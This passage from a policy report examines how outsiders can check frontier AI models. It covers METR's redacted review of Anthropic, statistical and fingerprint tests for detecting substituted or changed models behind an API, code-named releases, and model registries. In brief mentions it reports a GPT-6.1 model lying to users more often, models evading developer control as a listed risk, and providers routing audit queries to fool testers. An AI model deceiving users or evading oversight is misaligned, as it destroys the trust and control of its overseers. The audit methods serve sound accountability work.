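METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, but that other factors had probably mattered a good deal in late 2025. One Anthropic researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal polls, staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. A researcher who can set up an experiment in an afternoon may still have to wait weeks for the training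 run.

### What Anthropic redacted and what readers can still check

Anthropic let METR publish its highest-level conclusions but removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. The company said it removed confidential details that might help competitors develop AI faster. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, acknowledged that the removals made METR's work harder to check.

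Anthropic's reason is plausible. A description of how the company gets more research out of its models would be valuable to a rival and could speed up the race that Amodei wants to slow. But the same reason would apply to almost any trade secret. The amount redacted seems to depend on a report's subject. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of the AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, contains almost no redactions that affected its conclusions.

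METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers can at least see where the gaps are. They can also reanalyse the published graph. In *dprkay's Shortform*, a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, dprkay (2026) redrew it without METR's trend lines and then with different sets of models. dprkay thought the points also fitted a one-time jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before, a smaller acceleration than METR's 1.9 times.

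The graph is also one of the few public records that place individual unreleased models on a timeline, under labels such as "Model 2" and "Model 4". dprkay noticed that two of them shared dates with public models and inferred that each pair were versions of the same underlying model. Counting every label as a withheld model would probably give too high a number, because an early version of a product is not a withheld model. The graph doesn't show why Anthropic released some versions and kept others.

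Readers can't check the scores of the unreleased models, the interviews or the 80% estimate. Anthropic's own staff disagreed about how much of the speed-up came from AI, so someone else with the same evidence might well have reached a different figure. METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

### The August risk report

METR had also read both versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic said AI was making research at the company significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported this to investors on 14 August. According to Brinsa, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 in the private version and thought it was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

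METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. This is below two, but METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public report therefore understated the acceleration, mainly by omitting how close the estimate was to two and how unsure the company was about it.

The rounding matters because of the threshold in Anthropic's policy. According to Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Anthropic meets that threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from its models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that the models had already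 crossed the early warning threshold.

Readers of the public report had no reason to suspect this until METR published its review on 5 November, almost twelve weeks after the Benzinga article. That week, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but had seen only the public version of the assessment, thought the company had already crossed it. On 10 November Anthropic amended its filing to say that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones.

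METR's access made a difference because readers who had only the August report could criticise its reasoning but had no way to know that the private version was less certain.

### Government institutes

The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, also test models under voluntary agreements with developers. In late 2024, when CAISI was still called the US AI Safety Institute, the two published joint reports on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and on OpenAI's o1. The reports came out after the releases and covered the models' abilities in areas such as biology and cybersecurity, but not whether the companies should have released them.

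CAISI has been freer to publish when it didn't need a developer's cooperation. In September 2025 it released a long, critical evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose weights anyone can download. For closed models, outsiders often depend on the developer's system card for test results, as with the UK institute's tests of GPT-6 Astra. Neither source reveals results from the classified federal benchmark.

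In September 2026, press reports suggested that OpenAI and Anthropic might not give the UK institute their new models. Unlike the EU's AI Office, the institute has no legal power to demand a model. One possible obstacle is the secret US framework, which Conner thought might restrict sharing models with foreign governments. The Astra card, dated 3 September, shows that the institute had access to at least that model. If later cards omitted the institute's results, that would be only weak evidence that it had lost access, because the developer chooses what to include.

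Official and private evaluators also work together. METR partners with the UK institute and gives the European AI Office technical assistance, so when two of these bodies agree, they may be relying on methods from some of the same people.

### Whistleblower channels

An employee may know things that no evaluator thought to ask about. California's SB 53 protects staff whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for reporting to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with the power to investigate. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe one of two things:

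- the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk;
- the developer has violated SB 53.

Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who made a report and inform their directors every quarter. California's general whistleblower law covers other employees who report violations of the law to the government. SB 53 doesn't list journalists or outside evaluators as recipients of reports, so staff who talk to the press, as Mills's sources did, depend mainly on staying anonymous.

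Suppose a safety researcher at the company behind Model X learns that executives have shelved the stronger variant. SB 53 would not protect the researcher for reporting this, because cancelling a release is not a violation and usually reduces the danger. If staff kept using the variant in a way the researcher thought could be catastrophic, the researcher could tell the Attorney General. The public would then see at most an anonymised entry in the annual summary that the Attorney General must produce from 2027.

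The EU's AI Office opened a reporting tool in November 2025. People with a professional connection to a model developer can send documents in any official EU language and answer follow-up questions without giving their names. EU rules against retaliation have covered reports about breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026, although they would probably give little protection to a researcher employed in San Francisco.

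### The dismissals at OpenAI

In October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company said on 9 October that an investigation had found "they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI called this a breach of trust and denied that the dismissals concerned safety or speaking out. It did not say what information the three had mishandled.

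Korbak said he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face attack. He replied that talking to METR was his job, and said he got no further details. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable. The researchers' letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups said he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes the company fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

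EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026) presents the case as a dispute over how staff may work with outside evaluators. The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because an employee with permission to talk to METR could still break a rule about what to share. To judge whether Korbak broke such a rule, an outsider would need the messages, the policy and whatever OpenAI had agreed to show METR, none of which is public. Even proof that he broke one would not settle OpenAI's motive, because a company can enforce a real rule selectively.

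SB 53 would probably not have protected Korbak's conversations with METR, since METR is not one of the law's listed recipients and Korbak described the conversations as ordinary work. That is a weakness in the law now that companies are inviting evaluators in. Evaluators learn a lot from employees who explain what the data mean, and those employees may say less if they can't tell which answers could get them fired. *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* (Dent, 2026) reports that the researchers feared communications about the dismissals had already chilled open disagreement.

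### Whether evaluators can be candid

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can revoke any authority it grants. He also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of them. He writes that an accountant with comparable ties to a client would probably have to withdraw from the audit.

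Gyges is right about METR's authority. METR can publish an objection, but nothing suggests that it can stop a release. Under Anthropic's criteria, evaluators should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally. METR takes no payment, but it can't do this kind of work without access, which Anthropic can withdraw.

METR's publications are evidence that this dependence has not silenced it. It called the February evidence inadequate, and in November it questioned the wording of a risk report while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares. Cutting METR off would also embarrass Anthropic after its public promises of access. But these examples can't show what METR left unasked or softened. Its reviews of the February and August reports also concluded, as Anthropic had, that the risk was low. The risk may simply have been low, but METR has not yet found that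 a model Anthropic wants to sell is too dangerous, which would be the hardest test of its access.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) proposes reducing the need for trust by having evaluators publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that other scientists can judge both the evaluators and the companies. She thinks a careful reader of METR's report on the Hugging Face attack could interpret the evidence about as well as she could. The November assessment falls well short of that standard because of the redactions.

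A second evaluator with the same access could check METR's reading of the redacted evidence without making that evidence public. This would help most if Anthropic did not choose the evaluator. The European AI Office is best placed to do this because it can demand access to a model and request documents, and it doesn't need to stay on good terms with the company to keep its access.

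## Testing from outside which model is being served

Anyone with an ordinary account can question a model and analyse its answers without needing access to the developer's records. This can reveal a change the developer never announced, or identify a model it has put online under a code name.

### What a model's name refers to

A customer who keeps requesting a model by the same name may get different models over time. Abraham and Bucknall found in *Silent Updates* (2026) that DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" for 19 months while the model behind it went through ten releases. A name like this is an alias, which the developer points at whichever version it currently recommends. All nine developers in the study also offered dated or numbered versions, but only two published a list showing which version each alias stood for. None of the seven developers that had a chatbot disclosed which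 dated version it used.

A fixed version can change too. The company can rewrite the hidden instructions the model receives before each conversation, or adjust the filters around it. It can quantise the model, which means storing the weights with fewer digits to make it cheaper to run. It can also use a router, a program that sends some requests to a different model.

None of the nine developers gave outsiders a way to confirm that the model answering them was the one the developer had evaluated for safety. For example, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 describes "gpt-5-main", while customers could request "gpt-5-2025-08-07". The card doesn't specify which dated version OpenAI tested. Replicate, a hosting service, labels models more precisely, using a hash of each model's contents, so a tester can record the hash and request exactly the same version later.

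### Comparing two sources of text

Models choose their words partly at random, so two different answers to one question prove nothing. A tester has to compare two collections of answers. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a statistical test for this and applied it to Meta's open-weight Llama models. It has five steps:

1. Choose the prompts. The main test used 25 fragments of Wikipedia articles in five languages, which the model had to continue.
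2. Collect about ten answers per prompt from a reference copy of the model, and as many from the commercial service at the same settings.
3. Measure how similar two answers to the same prompt are by lining them up and counting the positions where they have the same character.
4. Calculate the distance between the two collections.
5. Work out how often chance alone would produce a distance that large.

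The distance in step 4 is

distance = (average similarity within the reference answers) + (average similarity within the service's answers) − 2 × (average similarity between the two)

If both collections come from the same model, answers should be about as similar across the collections as within them, and the distance should be close to zero.

Step 5 starts from the null hypothesis that the two sources produce answers with the same probabilities. If so, it doesn't matter which answer came from which source, so the tester can shuffle all the answers into two new piles many times and recalculate the distance each time. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give a distance at least as large as the original one. If it is below a level chosen in advance, often 5%, the tester rejects the null hypothesis.

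Suppose a tester asks each source to name a colour five times. The reference copy answers blue four times and red once. The service answers green four times and red once. A pair of answers scores 1 if they match and 0 otherwise. Each set of five answers contains ten pairs, of which six match, so the average similarity within each set is 0.6. Of the 25 pairs with one answer from each source, only the two reds match, so the average similarity between the sets is 0.04. The distance is 0.6 + 0.6 − 2 × 0.04 = 1.12. There are 252 ways to divide the ten answers into two sets of five, and only four of them give a distance that large. The p-value is 4/252, or 1.6%, so the tester concludes that the sources differ.

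If the service had instead answered blue three times and green twice, the distance would be only 0.04, and 44% of the divisions would give a distance at least that large. The tester could not then reject the null hypothesis, though the service might still be running another model that often answers blue.

A test's power is the probability that it detects a real difference. With ten answers per prompt, the test had a median power of 77.4% against models that Gao and colleagues had quantised (compressed by storing the model's numbers with fewer digits) or watermarked (altered so that software can recognise their text). It was much less likely to detect the mildest quantisation, which halves the number of digits. It always detected a swap between unrelated models, but could miss about a quarter of swaps between close relatives in the Llama family.

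In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial endpoints, each being one company's version of one model. They covered nine companies and four Llama models. Eleven endpoints failed, meaning that their answers differed from those of both the full-precision and half-precision copies of Meta's published weights. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Perplexity's endpoints failed every test, and its version of one small Llama model differed from Meta's original about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo did.

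A company might have quantised the model, added a watermark or incorrectly set up the random choice of words, so these failures do not show that anyone cheated. Liang co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed, but he disclosed his role and said the company had not seen the work before publication.

### Closed models

Outsiders have no reference copy of a closed model such as Claude or GPT-6, because only the developer and its hosting partners have the weights. A tester can compare a reseller's answers with those from the developer's official service, or compare a service's current answers with its earlier ones. Neither method shows that the answers used as the baseline came from the model the developer evaluated for its system card.

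*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) applied the first method to unofficial resellers, which are popular in countries where the official services are unavailable. It identified 17 resellers in the code behind 187 academic papers and tested 24 endpoints at three of them. Eleven endpoints failed a fingerprint test, which checks a model's answers to a set of questions against those of known models. At two resellers, the model sold as GPT-5 most resembled GLM-4-9B, a small open model. Some of the 187 papers may therefore have attributed their results to the wrong model.

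An endpoint could pass the fingerprint test and still perform worse than the official service. All three resellers' versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash had the right fingerprint but scored about 37% on medical exam questions, against 84% for Google's official service. Zhang and colleagues also tried the methods on endpoints whose real models they knew. Model Equality Testing missed 18.67% of the substitutions and raised false alarms in 4.67% of tests on honest endpoints. Fingerprinting missed 5% and raised false alarms in 3%.

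Checking whether a reseller is serving the model it claims no longer costs much. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test based on the stable biases models show when choosing from a short list of options, such as letters, numbers or colours. The test sends a reseller five such questions 50 times each and compares the answers with 1,000 stored answers per question, usually from the official service. The researchers tried it on 16 models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, substituting each model for every other. For the four models they studied most closely, more than 99.5% of the verdicts were correct, and an audit cost between $0.003 and $0.048. The main weakness is that an honest reseller can fail the test because of a changed setting.

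Substitution is harder to catch when a provider swaps the model on only some requests. In *KBF* (2026), a cheap substitute had to answer between 15% and 34% of requests, depending on the models, before two rounds of testing caught it 95% of the time. For a substitute of similar quality, the range was 22% to 55%. The study also audited eleven reseller platforms, where most of the suspicious endpoints were sold as Claude. In *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026), Zhang, Zhang and Qin estimate the share of diverted requests by asking for random numbers or strings. But a dishonest provider can learn to recognise test questions and send only those to the genuine model, according to *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025).

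### Watching a service over time

Researchers can also apply the second method, comparing a service with its own past, to the developer's official service. For *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent the letter "x" to 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months. They recorded log probabilities, which some services report and which are the scores a model gives to possible next words. These scores fluctuate slightly even when nothing has changed, so the team looked for large, sudden shifts.

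The team found 37 suspected changes at seven of the ten providers, and 34 of them affected open-weight models. When the team asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, two declined to give details and two did not reply. It found no changes at OpenAI's 19 endpoints. This is good evidence that those endpoints were fairly stable, but the team set a high threshold to avoid false alarms, so it could have missed small changes.

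Only 23% of the working endpoints on OpenRouter, a marketplace for models, reported log probabilities. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) detected model changes without them by searching for prompts on which a model is almost evenly split between two words. On such prompts, a tiny change to the model can shift its answer toward one of the words. They monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. One matched an entry in Together AI's public change log, made when the company redirected requests for an older Mistral model to an entirely different model.

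Most detected changes have no such confirmation, and some are accidents. The same paper cites faults in Anthropic's infrastructure in 2025 that made Claude's answers worse. At their peak, they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4, yet they went undetected for weeks. From outside, such a fault can look the same as a deliberate update.

*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) cites an earlier study to justify continuous monitoring. That study found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 changed substantially within months, but it is weak evidence of secret updates because it compared versions that OpenAI had openly labelled as different.

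Testers may also face legal risks. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine developers had terms that banned benchmarking or restricted competitive use in ways that could cover benchmarking. They propose legal protection for good-faith testing for research or oversight. Without that protection, a developer could cut off a tester's access because it disliked the results.

### Unreleased models under code names

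Developers sometimes let the public try a model before announcing it. Xi (2026), in *Auditing Anonymous AI Models*, counted 20 anonymous releases by nine companies in 2025 and 2026. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 appeared as "Quasar Alpha", and an early version of GPT-5.1 as "Polaris Alpha". Anyone can use such a model, but it has no official name and its users may not know who made it.

Asking a model what it is seldom helps. A model called "Ox Alpha" appeared on OpenRouter on 20 August 2026, and about 300 attempts to make it identify itself produced no credible answer. Xi instead looked at technical details that are harder to disguise. Of the 422 models OpenRouter listed, 48 could take in the same amount of text as Ox Alpha, and six of those also had the same limit on answer length.

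Xi then compared tokenisers, the programs that split text into tokens. Services report how many tokens each prompt contains, including any hidden instructions. If two models share a tokeniser, their counts should differ by the same number for every prompt, because only the hidden instructions differ. Ox Alpha's count was always 75 tokens higher than that of GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. Three unrelated models also showed a nearly constant difference on short prompts, but not on longer ones.

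By 23 August the evidence suggested that Ox Alpha belonged to the GLM-5.3 line. Three days later Zhipu confirmed that it was GLM-5.3-Flash. Xi had not predicted the "Flash" variant, and had not published a dated prediction, so readers have to trust the dates on the files. This is also a single success, and another anonymous model in the collection had gone more than eight months without being identified.

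Lists of available models and archived web pages show when a model appeared and preserve details that a company later changes. People also search app code for unfamiliar model names. A name in code is weaker evidence than a working model, since a programmer can add a placeholder for a product that the company never releases.

### Private variants on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, is a public site where users compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The votes produce a ranking that companies like to advertise. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined two million of these comparisons and found that a few companies had tested many private variants there before a launch. Meta tested 27 before releasing Llama 4. The companies did not have to publish the scores of variants they dropped, and nothing guaranteed that the version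 in the ranking was the one customers could use.

Choosing the best of many scores inflates the result even if no variant is better than the rest. Suppose 27 variants are equally good and random variation in the votes gives each score a standard error of 5 points. The highest score will be about 10 points too high on average.

In a statement that the blogger Willison quotes, Arena replied that it publishes a score only for the model a company releases. Willison objected that a company could still pick the variant with the highest score and leave the others unpublished. Arena also argued that the bias disappears quickly as users cast new votes, and that every company may test several variants. New votes do correct the score, but a company benefits most from a high ranking on launch day, before many users have voted.

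Arena (for a time called LMArena) promised to mark retired models. It also promised that if a company had tested more than ten variants at once, it would label the score "provisional" until it had 2,000 new votes. A company that tested exactly ten would avoid the label, and in the example above its best score would still be almost 8 points too high. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to limit the number of variants to about three and to publish every score permanently. Arena says in its policy that anyone can audit the ranking using its public data, but outsiders cannot audit scores it never publishes.

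Some of the paper's authors work at Cohere, whose models compete in the ranking, and they began the study after noticing that the site showed their own model less often than others. This gives them a motive to criticise Arena, but Arena confirmed in its reply the central fact that companies test several variants privately. The 27 entries are also evidence that Meta had versions of Llama it did not release, though these were probably closely related variants of one product.

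### Models that outsiders cannot question

All these methods work only if outsiders can query the model. In the Model X example, nobody outside the company can test the model before April. From April, a partner could test it if its contract allowed. From 1 June, anyone can ask a set of questions, store the answers, and repeat the same questions every week.

If the answers shifted in August, a tester would know roughly when the service had changed, but not whether the company had replaced the weights, rewritten the hidden instructions or moved the model to different chips, let alone why.

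Outsiders would see no sign of the stronger variant, which the company shelves on 1 September, unless the company had tested it in public under a code name. If an anonymous model disappeared from a comparison site that week, outsiders might suspect a cancelled release. But anonymous models also disappear when a planned test ends or when a company launches them under their real names.

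## Public registries of models and decisions

A registry records the same fields for many models, so readers can compare the models and see what information is missing. System cards and press reports rarely allow this. China runs the largest official registry, and the research institute Epoch AI maintains a detailed independent one. Both mainly cover models that developers have announced or put on sale, and neither records why a developer withheld a model.

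### China's lists of registered services

Article 17 of the Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) requires providers to assess the security of services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" and file them with the authorities. In practice, this covers most public chatbots and image generators. Article 2 exempts organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China, so internal deployment produces no registry entry.

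China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, publishes the filings it has accepted. According to its latest notice, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), it had accepted filings for 1,245 services by 31 October 2026, including 133 added in September and October. Local offices had separately registered 955 applications that only call a model already on the list. At the end of 2024, the totals were 302 services and 105 applications, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Published CAC Domestic Generative AI Services Filing List*.

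The fields include the model's name, the company that filed it, its territory and a registration number, as DataGuidance's *China* noted when the first list came out in April 2024. Providers must display the model's name and number in their products, so users can look up which registered model an application runs on.

Getting an entry involves testing by officials as well as paperwork. The pseudonymous writer Bit Wise describes the process in *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, based on interviews in 2024 with Chinese lawyers who had guided companies through it. A company first registers its algorithm, which is largely a formality. For a public chatbot, it then submits a security self-assessment, its rules for labelling data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. It also gives provincial officials accounts to test the model before launch. If the officials dislike the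 answers, the company adjusts the model and they test it again. The lawyers agreed that the officials would care most about the content of the answers.

The regulator publishes only successful registrations. Its November notice mentions one changed entry and no refusals. A company can always adjust its model and try again, so it never fails outright, but the process may take a long time. The Chinese news site 36kr estimated in May 2024 that China had 305 models and that about 45% of them had been registered. The other 55% were not all held up in registration, since universities and other research institutions had built 60 of the 305 and may never have meant to launch them.

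Scholars disagree about whether this is registration or licensing. Bit Wise quotes Angela Huyue Zhang, who reports that lawyers have observed that many companies now only have to register their security assessments. It also quotes Matt Sheehan, who writes that officials withheld acceptance until they were satisfied with a model's safety. The interviews support Sheehan's account for public chatbots. The lawyers also said that the procedure kept changing, so it may work differently now. If Sheehan is right, the published list shows the permits that officials granted, and nobody outside the government can see the ones they withheld.

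The list is also a poor guide to individual models. Qian analysed more than 6,000 Chinese filings in *China's AI Landscape* and found that they cover families of models. DeepSeek's V3 and R1, two very different models, share the single entry "DeepSeek". Filings typically take two to five months to appear, so the dates are late.

The total number of registered models also doesn't measure how many advanced models China has. Local governments pay companies to register, and Qian suspects that some entries exist mainly because of these payments. Shanghai's Xuhui District raised its maximum reward from 2 million to 5 million yuan (about $715,000) between 2023 and 2025. Many other entries are adaptations of registered models. Beijing Daily's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide* reported that developers had made 109 of the city's then 201 registered models by fine-tuning models already on the list.

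### Epoch AI's database

Epoch AI keeps a database of AI models, but developers are not required to report to it. Its staff search for new models every week with an automated tool, add others by hand, and aim to enter major releases within two weeks. Epoch AI's *Inclusion* sets three conditions for an entry: reliable documentation that the model exists, a component that learns from data, and evidence that someone trained it. The database held 3,545 models on 13 June 2026.

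Epoch AI marks a model as notable if it meets any of several criteria, such as setting a record on a recognised benchmark, having more than a million monthly users or costing over $1 million to train. Citations also count, but the threshold is given as more than 5,000 in Epoch's documentation and 1,000 on its front page. When a model family has many versions, Epoch favours the one that used the most computing power, so its database can miss a smaller version that more people use.

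Epoch also estimates each model's training compute, on which the legal thresholds depend and which developers of closed models seldom publish. Epoch AI's *Estimation* explains three methods. If Epoch knows the model's size and the amount of training data, it counts the operations, which for a language model comes down to the rule C ≈ 6 × N × D. If it knows the hardware instead, it calculates

compute = chips × seconds × peak operations per second × utilisation

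where utilisation is the share of their peak speed that the chips actually reach, usually 30% to 50% in large training runs. For example, OpenAI disclosed that its ImageGPT model took about 2,500 days of work by a single V100 chip, which can perform 125 trillion operations a second. At 30% utilisation, that gives 2,500 × 86,400 × (1.25 × 10^14) × 0.3, or about 8.1 × 10^21 operations.

For many closed models, Epoch has neither set of facts and estimates compute from benchmark scores instead. For each benchmark, it fits a curve of score against compute using models whose compute is known, then reads off the compute that would normally produce the closed model's score. When Epoch tested this method on models whose compute it already knew, the estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. An error of that size can put a model on the wrong side of a legal threshold. Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B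 used 7.9 × 10^24 operations, just below the EU's threshold of 10^25, but the method estimated 1.5 × 10^25.

Epoch publishes this uncertainty with its estimates. A record marked "Confident" should be right to within a factor of 3, one marked "Likely" to within a factor of 10 and one marked "Speculative" to within a factor of about 30, each with 90% probability. Epoch marks its estimate of 1.5 × 10^26 for Claude Opus 4 as "Speculative" and thinks the true number is probably between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26. California's threshold of 10^26 falls inside that range, so it's unclear from the estimate whether the model would count as a frontier model under SB 53.

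Epoch AI's separate list of models above 10^25 operations has 33 entries, plus 22 models that Epoch believes are below that threshold but cannot rule out. The newest entries date from about mid-2025, so the number of models above the threshold must now be higher. The list is the closest public substitute for the list of systemic-risk models that the European Commission has yet to publish.

The database includes unreleased models, and one field records whether a model has open weights, is available through a programming interface or is unreleased. But a model can be included only if someone has documented it. Llama 4 Behemoth is included because Meta announced it in April 2025, before it had finished training. Its entry still describes it as in training, so readers can't tell from it whether Meta later released, delayed or abandoned the model.

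### Other trackers, and the five questions

A few groups track what companies have promised. METR collects published safety frameworks. The Midas Project, which accused OpenAI of breaching SB 53, has run two trackers, one of the safety commitments companies made at a 2024 summit in Seoul and one of changes to their policies. These trackers show when a company quietly weakened a rule, but they don't follow individual models.

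Some registries list uses of AI. McKernon, Glasser and colleagues call New York City's the first significant one in *AI Model Registries* (2024). A 2019 mayoral order created it for algorithmic tools that help city agencies make decisions. Entries named the agency, the tool, its purpose and the date it came into use. The EU has a registry for high-risk systems, such as those used in education or policing. McKernon and colleagues describe this registry as mainly a directory of contacts.

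| Registry | Which model? | Who can use it? | Since when? | Who decided? | On what grounds? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's lists | The family, not the version | By implication, the public in mainland China | Roughly, and months late | The provider; the regulator's part is invisible | No |
| Epoch AI's database | Yes, usually the largest version | In broad categories | Publication date | The developer's name only | No |
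| Midas Project's trackers | No | No | Dates of policy changes | No | The promised rules only |
| New York City's list | The tool | The agency | Yes | The agency | The tool's purpose |

New York City could fill in most of the columns in its registry because each entry came from the agency that had decided to use the tool. A registry of frontier models would have to get the same information from companies that have reasons to withhold it.

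### Proposals for a national registry

In July 2023, Hadfield, Cuéllar and O’Reilly proposed in *It’s Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* that governments require developers to register any model at or slightly above the level of GPT-4, then OpenAI's best. Developers would confidentially describe each model's size, training methods, training data and known capabilities, but would not hand over the model or the data. Using an unregistered model would be illegal for customers as well as developers, so a bank buying access to a model would have a reason to ask for proof of registration.

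The fuller design by McKernon and colleagues, with Hadfield again among the authors, came out in September 2024.

| | 2023 proposal | 2024 design |
|---|---|---|
| Which models | At or slightly above GPT-4 | Above the models then deployed, judged by compute, size and data, with extra care for high-risk fields |
| When | Before anyone deploys or uses the model | Before public deployment, then a check twice a year |
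| Main contents | Size, methods, data, capabilities | The same, plus compute, hardware, security, test results, functions and monitoring after release |
| Who sees it | The government, in confidence | The government, with confidentiality "pragmatic" |
| Enforcement | Substantial penalties, removal from the registry, a ban on using unregistered models | Fines set as a percentage of annual turnover; users must verify registration |

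Both proposals keep registration separate from licensing. McKernon and colleagues argue that tests and safety standards for AI are too immature to be conditions for release, and that a registry should first help officials learn enough to write better rules. They insist a registry is not a "foot in the door" for excessive regulation.

The line between registering models and approving them is hard to maintain. Under the 2023 proposal, a government could remove a model from the registry for inadequate disclosure, which would make the model illegal to use. Officials could therefore withdraw models, though only on that ground if courts held them to the proposal's terms. In China, the earlier algorithm registry let companies file within ten working days of launching a service, but officials now test chatbots before launch. A law could reduce the risk of registration becoming approval by making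 registration automatic once the form is complete and by giving the developer a quick appeal.

Both designs depend on deployment, which is the larger gap for this report's subject. A company that keeps a model for its own staff has no customers to ask for proof of registration, so the ban on using unregistered models would do little unless it also covered the staff. The 2024 design requires registration only before public deployment. It also lets a developer keep information up to date for only the most capable models in a family, which would make registration less work but could hide differences between versions, as China's lists do.

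The company behind Model X would have to register it by 1 June, or by 1 April if a pilot with 40 partners counted as public. It would not have to register the stronger variant it shelves in September. Neither proposal includes a field for the date of internal deployment, the people who approved a release or the reasons for withholding a model.

### Reporting in the federal bills of late 2026

Anthropic's leaked draft bill would create a register of evaluators, not models. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically assess a company and its frontier models. The company could pay them, provided the payment did not depend on the results. An evaluator that found an imminent risk of a kind listed in the bill would have to tell Commerce within 72 hours of finishing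 its assessment.

That would give officials a report that doesn't come from the developer, which they lack under California's SB 53. But the danger has to be on the scale of SB 53's catastrophic risks and come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. An evaluator who found that a model lied to its users more often than its predecessor, as OpenAI said of GPT-6.1 Astra, would probably not have to report it within 72 hours.

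The draft could also shrink the public record. *Anthropic wrote its own AI safety bill* (BagheeraAltered, 2026), a newsletter's summary of Politico's report, says the draft would override certain state laws on disclosure and incident reporting. If that included SB 53's requirement to publish transparency reports, the public would lose documents it gets today, and the 72-hour reports to Commerce would not replace them unless Commerce made those reports public. Anthropic has since promised to revise the draft, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026).

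Critics mostly attacked the limits on the government's power to stop a release. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, considers the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill by Representatives Obernolte and Trahan, and argues that the draft might make it legally harder to block a dangerous model.

In the November essay that announced Anthropic's delays, Amodei asked for a law that would do more. It would include mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators working inside the companies, and a government power to block risky training. Companies would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Enforcing that wait would require a dated record of when the stronger model was ready and when the company began using it to build its successor. None of the laws now in force provides such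 a record of internal models, though it could stay confidential.

### Two precedents from medicine

Drug companies could once run several trials and publish only the favourable ones. Registration makes this harder because the company enters the trial in a public database before it knows the results, so an unfavourable trial that goes unpublished still leaves an entry without results. In 2005, leading medical journal editors stopped accepting trials that had not been registered in advance. A 2007 US law required companies and universities to register most trials within 21 days of enrolling the first patient and to post the results within a year of completion.

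Compliance was poor for a long time. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (*The Lancet*, 2020) checked 4,209 trials that were due to report under the American law. Only 1,722 (41%) had posted results on time, while 964 had posted them late and 1,523 had posted none. The law allowed fines of more than $10,000 a day, but the government had not yet imposed any.

These figures suggest that enforcement is weak but registration is useful. DeVito and colleagues could count the missing results only because the trials were in the database. Nobody can do the same calculation for frontier models, because there is no public list of the models developers trained or the tests they planned. The European AI Office could do part of this calculation by comparing the notifications it receives with the Model Reports.

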